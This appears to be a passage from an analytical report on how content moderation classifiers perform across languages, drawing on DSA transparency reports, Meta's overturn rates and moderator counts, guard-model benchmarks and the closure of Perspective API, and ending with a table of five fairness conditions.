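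The ranges allow for rounding. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, and Snapchat reported 0.84. Perhaps the company averaged over countries or measured the three quantities on different samples. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) also records that a second version was issued on 1 April 2026, and Trujillo and colleagues don't specify which version they used. If other platforms averaged similarly, their implied shares are only rough.

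Even so, a range from 1 to 96 percent suggests that the platforms tested their systems on very different material. TikTok, X and Pinterest probably used content that their systems or users had already picked out as suspicious, which can greatly inflate recall. Suppose users post 1,000 harmful videos, the platform's systems pick out 600 of them for checking, and the classifier flags 564 of those. Recall is 94 percent among the 600 checked videos but 56 percent among all 1,000. TikTok's recall of 0.938 is therefore weak evidence that it misses a smaller share of harmful content than Facebook does.

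### Why the reports can't be turned into AUCs

Precision and recall describe one threshold, so each language's figures fix at most one point on its ROC curve. That still allows a wide range of AUCs. Suppose the threshold catches a share R of harmful posts and a share Q of harmless ones. A pair is certainly in the right order if the classifier flags the harmful post and not the harmless one, and certainly in the wrong order if it does the opposite. In all other pairs both posts are on the same side of the threshold, and their order is unknown. So

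R × (1 − Q) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − Q × (1 − R)

For Facebook, R is 0.52 and Q is close to zero, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.52 to almost 1. If the ROC curve is concave, as is usual, the lower limit rises to about 0.76, which is still too low to be informative.

The same limits apply to cross-language pairs, with R from the harmful post's language and Q from the harmless post's language, but only if the platform uses one threshold for both. If it flags German posts at 0.9 and Danish posts at 0.6, an unflagged German post may score higher than a flagged Danish one, so the reported error rates don't show how German and Danish posts rank against each other. A platform could therefore have perfect figures in all 24 languages and still have a score shift between languages, which it corrects with separate thresholds.

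Fully splitting a pooled AUC across 24 languages would take 576 AUCs (24 × 24), plus each language's share of the harmful and harmless test items. A platform could publish the same information more simply as a file listing the language, label and score of every test item, without the text.

The EU's other source of data can't fill the gap. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision, with the reason for it, to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these records for the half-year. The records contain no posts or scores and cover only content and accounts that a platform acted against. Calculating recall would also require the harmful posts that the platform missed, and calculating a false positive rate would require the harmless posts that it left alone.

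The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the matching categories now allow consistency checks between the database and the reports. The first checks found large discrepancies. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database has 0.17 million. LinkedIn reported 4 million, and the database has 0.15 million. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. Until platforms agree on what counts as an automated decision, it isn't clear which decisions their recall figures cover.

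### Meta's results by language

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025 and predates the template, uses a different indicator, the automation overturn rate, and breaks it down by language. This rate is the share of automatically removed content that Meta later restored. It ranges from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with English at 10.7 percent, German at 18.5 percent and Italian at 23.1 percent.

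The report also gives a pooled rate of 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together, which is lower than the rate in any of the 24 languages on Facebook. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the pooled figure must include other data. It includes Instagram, and it may also include account closures, since Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months and restored only 0.9 million after complaints. Someone who read only the pooled figure would expect far fewer reversals than Facebook's users had in any official language.

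It is tempting to conclude that Facebook's classifiers are four times as bad in Maltese as in Slovenian. But the overturn rate depends on who complains as well as on who is right. If Meta restores only posts that it removed wrongly, then

overturn rate = (1 − precision) × share of wrongful removals that Meta restores

If two languages both had a precision of 80 percent, but Meta restored 90 percent of the wrongful removals in one and 30 percent in the other, their overturn rates would be 18 and 6 percent. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy similarly objects to using appeals to measure precision, because some groups appeal much more readily than others. He also cites a group of experts commissioned by Facebook, who warned in 2019 that reversal rates shouldn't be the only public measure of accuracy.

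Overturn rates also depend on the kind of content. On Facebook in the EU, the posts Meta restored after complaints equaled 7.6 percent of removals for nudity but 1 percent for spam. A language with a lot of spam could therefore have a low overturn rate even if the classifiers handled each kind of content equally well in all languages.

Nor do the rates follow the number of people who can check the classifiers' decisions. The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026) counts the moderators that Facebook and Instagram share, for the second half of 2025:

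| Language | Overturn rate, January to June 2025 | Moderators, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 2,961 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 1,923 |
| Danish | 16.2% | 25 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 2 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |

Many of the Spanish and Portuguese speakers probably work on posts from Latin America. The low rate in Estonian could mean the classifiers make few mistakes there, or that few people can notice them.

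Moderators also affect the test labels, because Meta uses their decisions to train its classifiers and audits samples of decisions to check accuracy. If one person supplies most of the Maltese labels, a recall figure for Maltese largely measures agreement with that person. None of the eight platforms has moderators for all 24 languages, and LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have none who speak Danish.

Reviewers can label the same content differently after their training changes. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples. If such changes can move a measurement by about half, differences in reviewer training between languages could easily create or hide a gap in recall.

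### Meta's global precision

Meta began to publish the worldwide precision of its enforcement in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). According to Meta, precision was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Davy's complaint that the company doesn't publish its precision is therefore out of date, but Meta gives only one figure per platform for all languages combined.

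Precision is an average over removals, so a small language affects it more than it affects a pooled AUC, but still only slightly. If a language accounts for 1 percent of removals and half of those removals are wrong, a precision of 91.4 percent in the other languages becomes 91.0 percent overall.

Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of everything people post. In the third quarter of 2025, it removed less than 1 percent of all content and wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent. This is compatible with a precision of 91 percent, because 9 percent of 1 percent is 0.09 percent, but it sounds much better. Neither the precision nor the share wrongly removed includes harmful posts that Meta left up. Raising thresholds, as Meta announced in January 2025, tends to raise precision and lower recall, so publishing precision alone shows the improvement but hides any increase in missed harmful posts.

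An average can also hide a brief rise in errors. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period. Meta doesn't say which languages the bug affected.

### What developers of AI systems publish

The European Commission's list of services with DSA reports includes Google Search and Bing but no standalone chatbot, so the DSA template doesn't specify which metrics companies such as OpenAI should publish for the classifiers that screen their chatbots. The figures that developers of moderation and guard models do publish are hard to compare. OpenAI gives the area under the precision-recall curve by category of harm, *SingGuard* mainly gives F1 by test set, and the developers of Perspective and IndicGuard give AUC and F1 by language.

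A company choosing a filter for Portuguese customers can't use OpenAI's low figure for threatening harassment to predict how many threats in Portuguese the service will miss. The figure could be low because threats are rare in the test data, or because the model handles them badly in every language or only in a few. *SingGuard*'s pooled figures have a similar problem. Jigsaw's and IndicGuard's figures are more useful to the company, but it can't tell from an F1 or AUC within each language whether one threshold will suit every language.

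Developers of guard models could close most of this gap with little extra work. Most of their multilingual test sets already record each prompt's language, so reporting recall and the false positive rate by language would take no new labelling. Reporting by dialect is harder, because someone would first have to collect or identify text in each dialect.

### What auditors lose when Perspective closes

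Much of the public evidence about score shifts comes from Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026. Outsiders could send it any text and get back a score, which made three kinds of test possible.

Researchers could calculate AUCs on their own labelled data, as Buzelin and colleagues did for Portuguese tweets.

They could also change one feature of a text, such as its language or dialect, and compare the scores. These tests don't need toxicity labels, so they can be run in languages and dialects that have no labelled data.

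Outsiders could also repeat a test after an update. Borkan and colleagues, who worked with Jigsaw, compared Perspective's first and sixth versions and found that most of the misordered pairs were gone but the shift in scores remained. Once Perspective closes, outsiders won't be able to find out why its German scores cluster at a few exact values. They can still analyse scores they have already saved, but those cover only the texts that someone sent.

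OpenAI's moderation service also returns scores, and researchers can run open guard models such as Qwen3Guard on their own computers. These are good subjects for new audits, but they can't replace Perspective in an audit, because a finding about one classifier doesn't carry over to another. If a German news site switches classifiers, the score shift in German may disappear or grow, so the site will have to test the new classifier.

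The DSA entitles vetted researchers to request internal data from very large platforms. This data could include scores from the platforms' own classifiers or the results of internal tests. Davy considers this promising but thinks it will take time to learn what such requests can uncover. Applicants must belong to a research institution and get approval from a national regulator, so this is much slower than typing a sentence into Perspective.

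### The five conditions

One pair of groups is enough to show that a system fails a condition, but showing that it meets the condition requires evidence about every group, which none of these systems' results provide. IndicGuard comes closest to equal separation because its F1 hardly varies across the 11 languages it was trained on, but this was measured at only one threshold and on translated test data. Each failure in the table applies only to the system named, and others of the same kind may do better.

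| Condition | Perspective API | Large platforms' models | Guard models and prompt filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal separation within groups | Fails: AUC of 0.977 in English and 0.819 in Indonesian (Lees and colleagues) | Not disclosed: the reported metrics describe one threshold (Trujillo and colleagues) | Fails: AUC of 0.84 in English and 0.54 in Hindi in Latin letters for the larger Qwen3Guard (Sabadin and colleagues) |
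| Comparable scores across groups | Fails: German tweets score higher than their English translations (Nogara and colleagues) | Not disclosed: the reports contain error rates, not scores (Trujillo and colleagues) | Probably fails: NSFW-T flags more harmful and more harmless prompts in African American English (Kim and colleagues) |
| Equal error rates at the threshold in use | Fails at 0.7: many more tweets flagged in German than in English translation (Nogara and colleagues) | Partly disclosed: recall in 24 languages from Facebook and Instagram, in none from Pinterest (Trujillo and colleagues) | Fails: NSFW-T flags 16% of harmless prompts in standard English and 44% in Chicano English (Kim and colleagues) |
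| Equally valid labels | Fails in one test: the Portuguese labels include clear mistakes and follow a narrower definition than the English ones (Buzelin and colleagues) | Not disclosed, and doubtful for Maltese, with one moderator at Meta (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati) | Doubtful: translation quality varied so much that one African language had to be dropped (Abdullahi and colleagues) |
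| Test data that match live traffic | Unclear: the 12-language test used comments from real traffic, but translated them (Lees and colleagues) | Doubtful: TikTok's figures imply test items that were about 96% harmful (calculated from Trujillo and colleagues) | Doubtful: CREST's F1 is about 0.85 on translated tests and 0.57 on local cultural norms (Bansal and Mishra) |
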